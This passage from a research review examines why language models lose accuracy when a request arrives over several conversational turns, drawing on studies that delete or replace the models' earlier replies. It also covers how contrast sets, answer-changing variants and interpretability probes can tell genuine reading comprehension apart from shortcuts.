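To check whether long input alone was responsible, Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies in 96 of these cases with random Wikipedia passages of the same length. The judge then found no carry-over in any of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an error can hardly carry over from a reply that has been removed. They also don't report how many of the 96 errors would have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the history unchanged.

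Some of these conversations began with a passage the user had pasted in, but Huang and colleagues don't report separate results for them. The study therefore shows that models often don't need their earlier replies in ordinary chats, but not whether those replies make them rely less on a passage.

Li, Fu and colleagues used better controls in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2027). They ran five models, from Qwen3-14B to GPT-5.6 Luna, on Laban and colleagues' six tasks. In each finished conversation, they then replaced every reply before the last with "Acknowledged." and had the same model write the final answer again.

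Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7 out of 100. Scores rose by 22.3 points on tasks that require calling software functions but fell by 13.3 on programming, presumably because the earlier replies contained code that the model needed to revise. DeepSeek V3.2's average score fell by 14.9 points, while the other four models' averages rose.

Length doesn't seem to explain the gains. On 264 conversations, replacing the original reply with "Acknowledged." raised the score by 6.9 points, and repeating the word to match the original reply's word count raised it by 6.8. This control is approximate because it matched length in words rather than in the tokens that models process.

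Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone much worse than the one-message version. At least one replacement raised the score in 63.7% of them, but the researchers tried about six per conversation, so some successes must be luck. For 40 of Qwen3-14B's conversations, they compared 219 edits with unedited runs. The edited version did better in 57 cases, worse in 35 and the same in 127, with an average gain of 8.5 points per conversation. So individual replies did affect later answers, though less often than the 63.7% suggests.

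Only the summarising task has documents to read. Performance on it fell the least when the request was split up, and neutral replies had little effect.

### Systems that retrieve documents

In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) studied systems that search for passages before each reply, which gave the models a source text. They split 750 questions that require several facts into conversations, and tested ten language models with seven search methods and with no search, in a total of 1.5 million simulated conversations.

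With search, F1 fell by 5.1 points on average, or 11.7%, when each search used all the user's messages so far. It fell by 7.1 points when the search used only the latest message. To see where the loss came from, Handa and Azad added the version with all the pieces in one message:

total loss = (original question − pieces in one message) + (pieces in one message − pieces over turns).

The first difference measures the effect of rewording the question, and the second measures the effect of spreading it over turns. Averaging their results over the seven search methods gives a loss of about 5.8 points from rewording and a gain of about 0.6 from the turns. But the conversation had the advantages that each turn brought another search and the scorer counted the best answer given at any point. With no search, spreading the question over turns lowered the score by 1.5 points.

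Handa and Azad nevertheless conclude that models often fail to combine evidence across turns. Their best support is a comparison of cases where retrieval found every necessary passage for both the original question and the conversation. F1 was still 11.6 points lower for the conversation.

That comparison includes the effect of rewording. Also, according to their formula, the model receives the conversation so far and the passages from the current search, but not those from earlier searches. If the second search finds a fact and the fourth doesn't, the only trace of that fact at the fourth turn is whatever the model wrote about it. A low score might then mean that the model no longer had the evidence, not that it failed to use it. Deleting the replies could make this worse by removing that trace. Handa and Azad didn't try deleting them, so their study has a source text but doesn't isolate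 the effect of earlier replies.

### A test of reliance on evidence, using video

The most direct test is in *The Cost of Conversation* (Suresh, Sonale and colleagues, November 2026), which used video instead of text. The first message of every conversation contained 24 frames from a video and an incomplete question, such as which object the user was thinking of. The frames stayed in view throughout. Two to seven clues then identified the answer, for example that the object collides with something blue. All the clues were true, and their wording was fixed in advance.

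The researchers tested 18 models on 10,023 questions about 6,822 videos. The models kept 97.0% of the accuracy they had with one ordinary paragraph when the clues came as a list in one message, and 75.2% when the clues came one per turn. Every model did worse over turns than with the list, by between 6.3 percentage points (OpenAI's o3) and 42.0 (the open model InternVL3.5-8B). Only the last answer counted, so early lucky guesses couldn't raise the score.

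Suresh and colleagues then edited the replies of six models on 3,218 of the questions. The table shows accuracy in percent. In the last column, the final message repeats the question and all the clues, with the earlier replies still in place.

| Model | Replies kept | Replies deleted | "Noted." | Wrong answer planted | Clues repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.6 | 50.8 | 47.1 | 15.7 | 46.2 |
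| InternVL3.5-8B | 35.1 | 45.1 | 42.5 | 17.6 | 46.8 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 40.4 | 52.5 | 49.2 | 23.2 | 48.9 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 22.4 | 24.8 | 21.7 | 5.9 | 25.8 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 20.8 | 27.1 | 7.9 | 8.9 | 26.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.2 | 53.8 | 55.1 | 46.0 | 50.4 |

Deleting the replies helped every model, even though the clues were still in separate messages. It closed roughly four fifths of the gap between separate messages and a single paragraph for Qwen, but only about a quarter for LLaVA. Hiding the replies while keeping the positions of the remaining text brought nearly the same gains (2.2 to 12.6 points on the five open models), so shifted positions don't explain the improvement from deletion.

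Replacing a model's earlier replies with neutral text can also cause problems. Kimi's accuracy fell sharply when its earlier replies were replaced with "Noted." because it copied that word as its final answer to 2,126 of the 3,218 questions.

Higher accuracy after deletion doesn't by itself show that a model is using the video more. To test that, Suresh and colleagues greyed out some of the frames. In one version they greyed the frames that showed the relevant event, and in the other an equal number of different frames. They measured

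sensitivity = accuracy with irrelevant frames greyed − accuracy with supporting frames greyed.

A model that ignores the video should score about zero, because it makes no difference which frames are missing. These are the averages for seven models:

| How the clues arrived | Sensitivity, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One paragraph | 15.0 |
| One list | 15.5 |
| Over turns, with replies kept | 5.7 |
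| Over turns, with replies deleted | 13.7 |

The models' answers depended much less on the supporting frames when the context included their earlier replies. Deleting those replies restored most of that dependence and raised sensitivity in all seven models.

Some of the drop in sensitivity occurs because a model that is usually wrong has less accuracy to lose when the evidence disappears. But on the full set of questions, these seven models kept on average about 69% of their one-paragraph accuracy over turns and only 38% of their sensitivity (5.7 of 15.0).

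A more charitable explanation is that the models used their earlier replies as notes. A model that has already described the collision can answer from that description when the frames are grey. But deleting the replies made the models more accurate, so they seem to have been relying on notes that were less reliable than the video.

None of the text studies above includes a comparable test. Researchers could build one by removing either the sentence that supports the answer or another sentence of the same length, then running each version with the model's earlier replies kept and again with them deleted. The effect might be smaller than with video, because current models probably find a sentence in a short passage more easily than an event in 24 frames. The models answered only about half of the video questions correctly even when they had everything in one paragraph.

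### Pieces, length or an early mistake

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute models' failures in multi-turn conversation to the way information arrives. They argue that guessing early is a rational strategy for a model trained to be helpful, since users dislike endless requests for clarification. Problems start when the user ignores the guess and adds another detail, which the model may take as confirmation. If Jay's friend hears "three hours" and replies only that some snowballs melt, it's unclear whether the friend is correcting the answer or adding to the story.

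This probably explains some of the early guesses. Liu and colleagues go further, arguing that the ambiguity limits performance in a way that larger models can't overcome. They point out that the models in Laban and colleagues' study all lost a similar proportion of their scores. But the user's messages contain all the necessary facts by the last turn, and models do well when they get the same facts as a list. The losses also vary across studies. o3 kept only 64% of its score on Laban and colleagues' tasks but 94% on the video questions, and Gemma-4-31B, one of Handa and Azad's ten models, lost just 0.7 F1 points.

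Longer input is a less convincing explanation. All of Laban and colleagues' tasks fitted within 20,000 tokens, and most within 8,000, which is short for the models they tested. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, performance fell sharply even when a request was split into only two parts. Li and colleagues' neutral text also helped about equally whether it was one word or as long as the original replies.

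There is better evidence that an early mistake can mislead a model. Planting the same wrong answer in every earlier reply lowered accuracy for all six video models, by 28.9 points for Qwen but only 2.2 for GPT-4.1. This test is harsher than most real conversations, where the mistakes vary and some replies are right. In two thirds of the conversations that Li and colleagues improved by replacing a single reply, replacing a different one also worked, so a failure can't always be traced to one mistake.

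These explanations partly overlap. When a request arrives in pieces, the model is more likely to guess early, and the guess stays in the conversation. Deleting the replies removes the guess but leaves the request in pieces, which may be why deletion usually recovers only some of the loss. In conversational question answering, the model has the whole passage when it answers the first question, so it has less reason to guess. It can still misread the passage, and the misreading becomes part of its input in the same way.

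### When the model needs its earlier replies

Deleting every reply would make some questions impossible to answer. In one of Huang and colleagues' conversations, a user asks for references and then complains that "the second one" doesn't work. Without the model's list, nobody could tell which reference the user means. "What did the other one do?" is similarly unclear if the only earlier question was which sibling baked the bread. In their sample, 36.4% of later user messages made sense alone, and another 30.5% gave feedback specific enough that a model could often write a new answer without seeing its earlier replies. The remaining 33.1% referred to earlier parts of the conversation without such detail.

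A deletion test of reading comprehension should therefore use questions that stay clear without the earlier replies, such as the one about the baker. For other questions, researchers could replace a wrong reply with a correct one, though this would also give the model the hints that a gold history contains.

In Li and colleagues' tasks with right-or-wrong answers, replacing the model's earlier replies with neutral ones turned 50.9% of failed conversations into successes and 14.7% of successful ones into failures. The counts were closer, at 303 and 195, because more conversations had succeeded to begin with. Some conversations in both groups would probably have changed outcome on a second run anyway.

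Sometimes a model needs an earlier question but should disregard its earlier answer. *When History Helps and Hurts* (Sun, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with images, video and audio. A user might ask what colour the car is in one clip, then show another clip and refer back to the first question instead of repeating it. In longer conversations, the median accuracy of 13 models was 79.5% when the old answer was still correct and 48.5% when it wasn't. In both cases the model has to remember the question, so the difference suggests that the old answer, or the old clip, interfered.

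A more selective approach is to find the mistaken reply and leave the rest alone. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, present a method for conversations in which an assistant tries to work out what a user wants. Suppose someone asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records the opposite. When the user rejects the flight it suggests, the method considers which flights the user might want and how likely each one is. The suspicion attached to an earlier interpretation i is

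cᵢ = the total probability of all the flights that interpretation i rules out.

The method discards the interpretation if the suspicion is high, checks with the user if it is moderate, and keeps the interpretation if it is low. In free-form conversations, this reduced the extra turns needed to recover from a failure by 46 to 79% compared with the best alternative. In a conversation about a passage, the assistant could check "Tom baked the bread" against the text instead of asking the user.

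## What separates comprehension from a shortcut

A model that looks just past the last answer, rules out names already used or recalls a fact from training can give the same reply as a model that read the passage. To tell them apart, we need to know what reading a passage involves and what a test of it has to show.

### Three accounts of reading comprehension

In *On Making Reading Comprehension More Comprehensive*, Gardner, Berant and colleagues (2019) say that a person or machine understands a passage if it can correctly answer arbitrary questions about it. They call this condition sufficient but not necessary, since there are other ways to show understanding. They exclude questions that need an unrelated outside fact, such as the population of a country that the passage only names. But they include many questions that datasets rarely contain, such as how the sentences fit together and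 whether the author meant to inform or persuade.

In *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*, Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2021) use three levels from psychology to describe what a reader builds from a text: its words and grammar, the claims it makes and the links between them, and a "situation model", which is a coherent picture of the events, including their times, places, causes and goals. In their example, a princess climbs out of a tower while her mother sleeps and ends up in a forest. A model might answer "Where did the princess wander after escaping?" by looking for a place, even though the question seems to require linking several events. "What would happen if her mother was not sleeping?" requires the situation model, because the reader has to imagine events that the passage doesn't describe.

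A model can reach the right answer by a wrong process, so Sugawara and colleagues want tests to check the process too. They suggest asking about intermediate steps, such as who escaped and from where, and asking the same question about several versions of a passage. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which models correctly answered questions that combine several facts but got many of the component questions wrong.

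The three conditions that Ray Choudhury and colleagues set for competence also cover how a model reaches its answers, since it must rely mainly on relevant information. But it doesn't have to use human methods. A system that predicted patients' health from an unknown drug interaction would qualify, as long as the interaction was real.

These accounts differ less than they seem to. If a model could answer any question about any version of a passage, few people would care how it did so. But a real test has a limited number of questions, written by people with habits, so evidence about the model's process helps predict how it would do on questions outside the test.

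### An experiment with comparisons and pronouns

Ray Choudhury and colleagues tested their conditions on four sizes of BERT and on RoBERTa-large, a related model trained on more text. One set of questions asked for comparisons, such as which of two films came out earlier. They replaced "earlier" with "later", which reverses the right answer, then repeated the test with comparison words that had not appeared in the models' training.

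The other set required the models to work out whom a pronoun refers to. For 100 of these questions, the researchers edited the passage so that the correct answer became a different person, but left the old answer in the text. For example, one passage in which the composer Górecki mentions an aunt in Auschwitz was edited to make her his nephew's aunt.

| Model (F1) | Comparison | Reversed | Reversed with new words | Pronoun | Edited passage |
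|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 99.4 | 98.9 | 77.2 | 92.0 | 70.7 |
| BERT-large | 98.9 | 93.1 | 68.7 | 86.2 | 50.8 |
| BERT-base | 98.4 | 91.8 | 58.1 | 82.5 | 39.2 |
| BERT-medium | 97.4 | 96.5 | 64.4 | 74.0 | 35.8 |
| BERT-small | 68.2 | 45.3 | 57.1 | 67.2 | 29.4 |

With familiar words, every model except the smallest seemed to understand comparison. Scores dropped with new words, and Ray Choudhury and colleagues conclude that the models had learned particular words instead of the general principle. That fits BERT-base well, because it scored close to the 50 or so expected from guessing between the two films named in a question. RoBERTa-large did much better than guessing, so it had probably learned part of the principle.

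The pronoun results are harder to interpret because Ray Choudhury and colleagues don't report how people did on the edited passages, and a low score doesn't show what a model did instead of following the pronoun. They tried a simple rule that finds the sentence most like the question and picks a name of the right type from it. This rule scored only 21.5 on the ordinary questions, while even BERT-small scored 50.9, so the models must have been using something better.

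### When is a clue legitimate?

The position of the last answer is often a good guide to where the next one is, so using it isn't obviously a fault. Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci (2020) found in *Compositional and Lexical Semantics in RoBERTa, BERT and DistilBERT* that for 85% of CoQA's development questions, the answer comes later in the passage than the previous answer.

What a question means can even depend on which part of the story the conversation has reached. In one of their examples, a story tells how Hans walked back into West Germany, and someone asks whether he was in East or West Germany. The right answer is East, because the question is about the time before his journey. A model that ignored the conversation's place in the story would have trouble working that out.

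Sugawara and colleagues argue that a pattern is a bias if it holds only in one dataset, but common-sense knowledge if it holds in everyday experience. Common sense can still be wrong in an unusual situation. The habit of asking questions in the order of the text appears in both CoQA and QuAC, and probably in many ordinary conversations, so it looks more like common sense than a quirk of one dataset.

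But a good reader uses such a clue only to decide where to look first, and looks elsewhere if the next sentence doesn't answer the question. To judge whether a model uses a clue legitimately, we therefore have to test it on questions where the clue points to the wrong part of the passage.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, ran this kind of test on natural language inference. They used SNLI, a dataset in which a model can guess many answers from the second sentence alone. RoBERTa was right 70% of the time with only the second sentence and 91% with both. The researchers took items that simple models could solve and rewrote the first sentence to change the right answer. For instance, the second sentence "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a first sentence set in a green field, but follows from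 one in which the ox carries her through the Sahara.

An ordinary RoBERTa, trained on the original data, got about 73% of the 300 rewritten SNLI items right. So it had learned to use the first sentence, even though it could often have answered without it. Srikanth and Rudinger describe their results as consistently above 70%, but accuracy was only 42% when the right answer changed from "neutral" to "follows".

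Other models rely more heavily on misleading clues. When Siblini and colleagues falsely marked the right answer as already used, the two QuAC models they tested did far worse than a model with no history. We therefore can't assume that a model will ignore a misleading clue, and have to test each model with each clue.

### What a drop in score means

A drop in score may only mean that the altered input is unfamiliar to the model, as Hooker and colleagues showed with damaged photographs. The altered input may also be harder for people, which researchers can check by testing them.

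A model may fail on altered examples only because they are unfamiliar. To check this, *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) briefly trains the model on a few of them and tests it again. If the model recovers, its original training data probably lacked such examples. If it doesn't, the model probably has a weakness. In one inference test, which added "and true is true" to a sentence, one of the two models regained over 90% of its lost performance after training on 100 altered examples. Neither model regained much when the alteration was misspelt words.

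However, a model may recover by learning a new shortcut. Liu and colleagues also trained BiDAF on SQuAD passages with a distracting sentence added at the end. After 400 examples, it had recovered more than 60% of the performance it had lost, but it did worse on ordinary passages, probably because it had learned to ignore the last sentence. A model trained on the repeat attack might similarly learn to skip whatever follows the last answer.

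Unfamiliarity doesn't explain every failure either. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) tested RoBERTa on facts in tables and found that extra training on altered tables didn't teach it to handle both the original and the altered ones. The paper takes this as a sign that better models or training methods are needed.

A simpler approach is to edit the passage so that it still looks like ordinary text. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025), natural edits to SQuAD passages lowered the F1 of BERT-like models by at most 3.06%, so a much larger drop after a natural edit needs another explanation. Researchers should still include a harmless edit for comparison, because rewording alone can change a language model's score. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) reports that replacing words with synonyms changed Mistral Large's score by 9.4 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice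 knowledge test, and by up to 3.8 points on SQuAD.

### What a steady score means

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis argue that if a model's score holds steady after the data is changed, that may only mean the change left other clues in place. They also wrote new inference items that none of their eight language models could have seen in training. Some items imitated the style of the MNLI test set, including its clues, and others avoided the best-known clues.

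All eight models got between 93% and 98% of the clue-free items right, so they could do the task without the clues. When the researchers deleted the nouns, every model kept more of its accuracy on the MNLI-style items, so the models could also use the clues. This suggests that the same model can both understand and take shortcuts, so models shouldn't be sorted into one group or the other. An ordinary score doesn't show which the model did on a given question.

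Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) say in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* that tests of whether a model follows the task have only "negative predictive power". They can reveal that it doesn't, but passing every test anyone has thought of can't confirm that it does, because nobody can test every possible change.

That is logically correct, but passing is still some evidence of comprehension, because each test rules out some shortcuts. Any rule that passes them all must respond correctly to changes in the passage, the question and the conversation. The more kinds of change it handles, the harder it is to distinguish from reading. So a model that passes many varied tests deserves some trust on similar passages, and less on very different ones.

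### One question and five variants

Here is a small set of such tests for a single follow-up question, starting from an invented passage:

> The zoo feeds its animals at nine. The seal eats fish in the pool. The rabbit eats carrots in the barn. The panda eats bamboo in the courtyard.

Someone asks what the seal eats (fish), what the rabbit eats (carrots) and then, "And the panda?" Compare a reader with four models that each follow one rule:

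- The position follower gives the next item of the same kind after the last answer.
- The copier repeats the last answer.
- The excluder gives an item of the same kind that hasn't been an answer yet.
- The memory model answers from general knowledge and ignores the passage.

The five variants are:

1. After the rabbit's sentence, add "The barn also stores the seal's fish."
2. Change the panda's food from bamboo to pears.
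3. Change the last sentence to "The panda eats carrots in the courtyard until the bamboo arrives."
4. Change the last sentence to "The panda sleeps in the courtyard, beside the bamboo."
5. Keep the passage, but change the earlier questions to where the seal and the rabbit eat (in the pool, in the barn).

| Version | Reader | Position follower | Copier | Excluder | Memory model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
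| Original | bamboo | bamboo | carrots | bamboo | bamboo |
| 1. Fish in the barn | bamboo | fish | carrots | bamboo | bamboo |
| 2. Pears | pears | pears | carrots | pears | bamboo |
| 3. Carrots for now | carrots | carrots | carrots | bamboo | bamboo |
| 4. Food not stated | doesn't say | bamboo | carrots | bamboo | bamboo |
| 5. Asked where | courtyard | courtyard | barn | courtyard | a guess |
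| Variants right | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | probably 1 of 5 |

Only the copier can be detected from the original question, but each of the four rules fails at least two of the variants. Combining two rules doesn't help much. For example, a model that gives the next *unused* food after the last answer passes variant 1 but still fails variants 3 and 4.

Variant 1 works like the repeat attack but uses ordinary prose instead of copied text, and variants 3 and 4 test for exclusion. In variant 2, the passage differs from what the model would expect but contradicts no fact, since a zoo can feed a panda pears. The model therefore has no good reason to reject the passage, as it might have if the passage placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This variant may be easy for newer models. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), when a passage conflicted with the models' training,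 four of five models followed the passage at least 94% of the time.

Variant 5 tests whether the model uses the conversation to work out what "And the panda?" means. If it ignored the earlier questions, nothing would prompt it to change its answer from a food to a place.

These variants wouldn't catch every shortcut. A model could pass all five by finding the words "panda eats" and returning the food or place that follows, depending on what the earlier answers were. To catch that, we could change the last sentence to "Bamboo is all that the panda will touch" or "The panda eats bamboo no longer, only pears," though another rule might pass those too.

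### Requiring every variant to be right

Average accuracy would be a poor way to score this test because the position follower and the excluder would each get 60%. If a model had to get all five variants right to earn any credit, both would score zero.

This is a much stricter standard. If a model gets each variant right with probability p, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting all n right is

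P(all right) = pⁿ.

A model that is right 80% of the time on each variant (p = 0.8) passes only about 33% of five-variant sets (n = 5), since 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.328.

Errors often aren't independent, because some passages are easier than others. A model that gets every variant right on 80% of passages and every variant wrong on the rest passes 80% of the sets. A model that fails exactly one of the five variants of every passage passes none, though both models have an average accuracy of 80%.

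Strict scoring also magnifies mistakes in the test itself. A perfect reader who loses 2% of the variants to bad reference answers would pass only about 90% of the sets, so people should take the test as well. The results can also depend on how answers are scored. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) compared language models' errors on true, false and fictional data, and the effect was three to four times larger with one judge model than with the others.

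### Evidence from contrast sets

Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets are the best-known use of this design. Experts made small changes to test questions or passages from ten datasets, usually so that the right answer changed. They didn't check which changes fooled a model, since that would have tailored the test to one model's weaknesses. In one passage, a secret agent has to stop the villain Tung-Tze, "armed with spy gadgets". Changing this to "even though he is armed with spy gadgets" means the villain has the gadgets, not the agent.

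Four of the datasets test reading. The last column shows the percentage of sets in which the model correctly answered the original and every changed version.

| Dataset | What it asks for | Original score | Score on changed versions | Whole set right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | arithmetic and the order of events | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0% |
| Quoref | whom or what a phrase refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9% |
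| ROPES | applying a described cause to a new case | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6% |
| BoolQ | yes or no | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0% |

The model's errors on BoolQ were far from independent. Each set had nearly five changed versions on average, so if the errors had been independent, the model would have got about one set in six completely right. It got 59% completely right, so its mistakes were concentrated in certain passages.

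Some of the changed questions were also harder for people. On Quoref, the researchers' own score fell 6.8 points, from 95.2 to 88.4, while the model's fell 15.1. The researchers call human performance comparable on the two versions, but greater difficulty could explain a good part of the model's loss on Quoref. On ROPES, people lost only 3 points, while the model lost 15.2.

These models date from 2019 and 2020, and none of the ten datasets is conversational. Later work has mostly extended the method by automating it. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to write 3,000 variants of SNLI items and had people check a tenth of them. This saves a lot of work, but *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), which studied pairs of sentences where only one is grammatical, warns that language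 models may favour items that are easy for models when deciding which to keep. People should therefore check the variants in a reading test, especially those where the right response is that the answer isn't in the passage.

The recent test most like the zoo test is in *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), which presents a way for a model to store a passage in a small set of added weights. The researchers wrote two versions of each passage that differed in one invented fact and asked the same question about both. They also tested passages that contradict the model's knowledge, passages about fictional people and places, and questions paired with the wrong passage. Each question stood alone, so the model had no earlier answer to follow, copy or exclude.

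### Linguistic skills on CoQA

Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci trained small versions of RoBERTa, BERT and DistilBERT (a compressed BERT) on CoQA, a conversational dataset, and sorted its development questions by the skill each seemed to need.

| Questions | Number | RoBERTa | BERT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7,983 | 81.2 | 76.9 | 66.6 |
| Answer is a number from 1 to 5 | 128 | 40.1 | 41.9 | 36.8 |
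| Answer falls under a negation | 436 | 72.9 | 68.9 | 56.7 |
| Passage has an unexpected name or noun | 433 | 78.6 | 74.1 | 58.9 |

In an example of negation, something in a story looks like a bird's belly but is not one, and turns out to be a bottle. A model asked what looked like a bird's belly may answer "a bird's belly" because those words match the question and it does not account for the "not".

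The models could only select text from the passage or answer yes, no or unknown. If a story listed three characters without using the word "three", they had no way to give the right answer, so their low scores on questions with small numbers as answers don't show that they couldn't count. When Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci added the numbers one to five as possible answers, RoBERTa's score on these questions rose from 40.1 to 68.8.

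The paper reports a gain of 42.1 points on these questions for a combination of several RoBERTa models. I doubt that figure because the same combination supposedly scored 81.7 on questions whose answer is yes, although every model in it scored at least 88.6 on them.

For negation, the researchers also trained BERT to mark the words that a "not" applies to, and its score on the negation questions rose from 69.7 to 79.7. They take such a gain as evidence that the original model lacked the skill. That is plausible for BERT, but the same training didn't help RoBERTa, whose score went from 73.5 to 73.0. RoBERTa either already had the skill and was failing for other reasons, or couldn't learn it from this kind of training.

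Comparing groups of questions also has a basic weakness, because questions with negation may be harder in other ways as well. Contrast sets avoid this by changing one thing about the same question. Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci did this for one question about a children's story in which cereal wins a race in a bowl of milk. Asked who is a good swimmer, BERT named a human character from the start of the story. When the researchers changed "cereal" to "Mark", it answered correctly. BERT could evidently find the right sentence, but relied on the answer to a "who" question looking like a person's name.

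### Evidence from inside the model

All these tests compare a model's answers. Looking inside the model might show how it reached a particular answer. That would help with the original zoo question, where a reader and three of the four rules all give "bamboo".

One common method is to score how much each input word contributed to the answer. Ray Choudhury and colleagues checked how often words like "earlier" scored significantly higher than less relevant words in comparison questions that their models answered correctly in both versions. They used two scoring methods. Occlusion hides a word and measures how the answer's score changes, while integrated gradients adds up how sensitive the model's output is to a word as its representation changes from a blank to the real word.

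Occlusion and integrated gradients gave opposite results. RoBERTa-large relied on the comparison word in 67.0% of cases according to occlusion, but 33.8% according to integrated gradients. For BERT-small, the figures were 16.3% and 86.3%. At least one method must be a poor guide to what these models were doing, so neither can show whether a model read the question properly.

A more direct method is to change something inside the model and see whether the answer changes. We could run the zoo passage with "pears" in place of "bamboo", save the model's internal activity at "pears", and insert it at "bamboo" while the model reads the original. If the answer changed to pears, that would be good evidence that the model takes the panda's food from the passage. If it stayed the same, the model might be answering from memory, or we might have changed the wrong part. This method also has a version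 of the unfamiliarity problem. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* notes that a network's internal parts almost completely determine one another, so changing one alone can create a state that no real input would produce.

Outsiders can't run such experiments on models whose weights the developer keeps private. Sugawara and colleagues also point out that understanding a model's internals doesn't tell us what a dataset measures. If matching the words "panda eats" is enough to answer a question, the question is a poor test of reading, however the model answered it.
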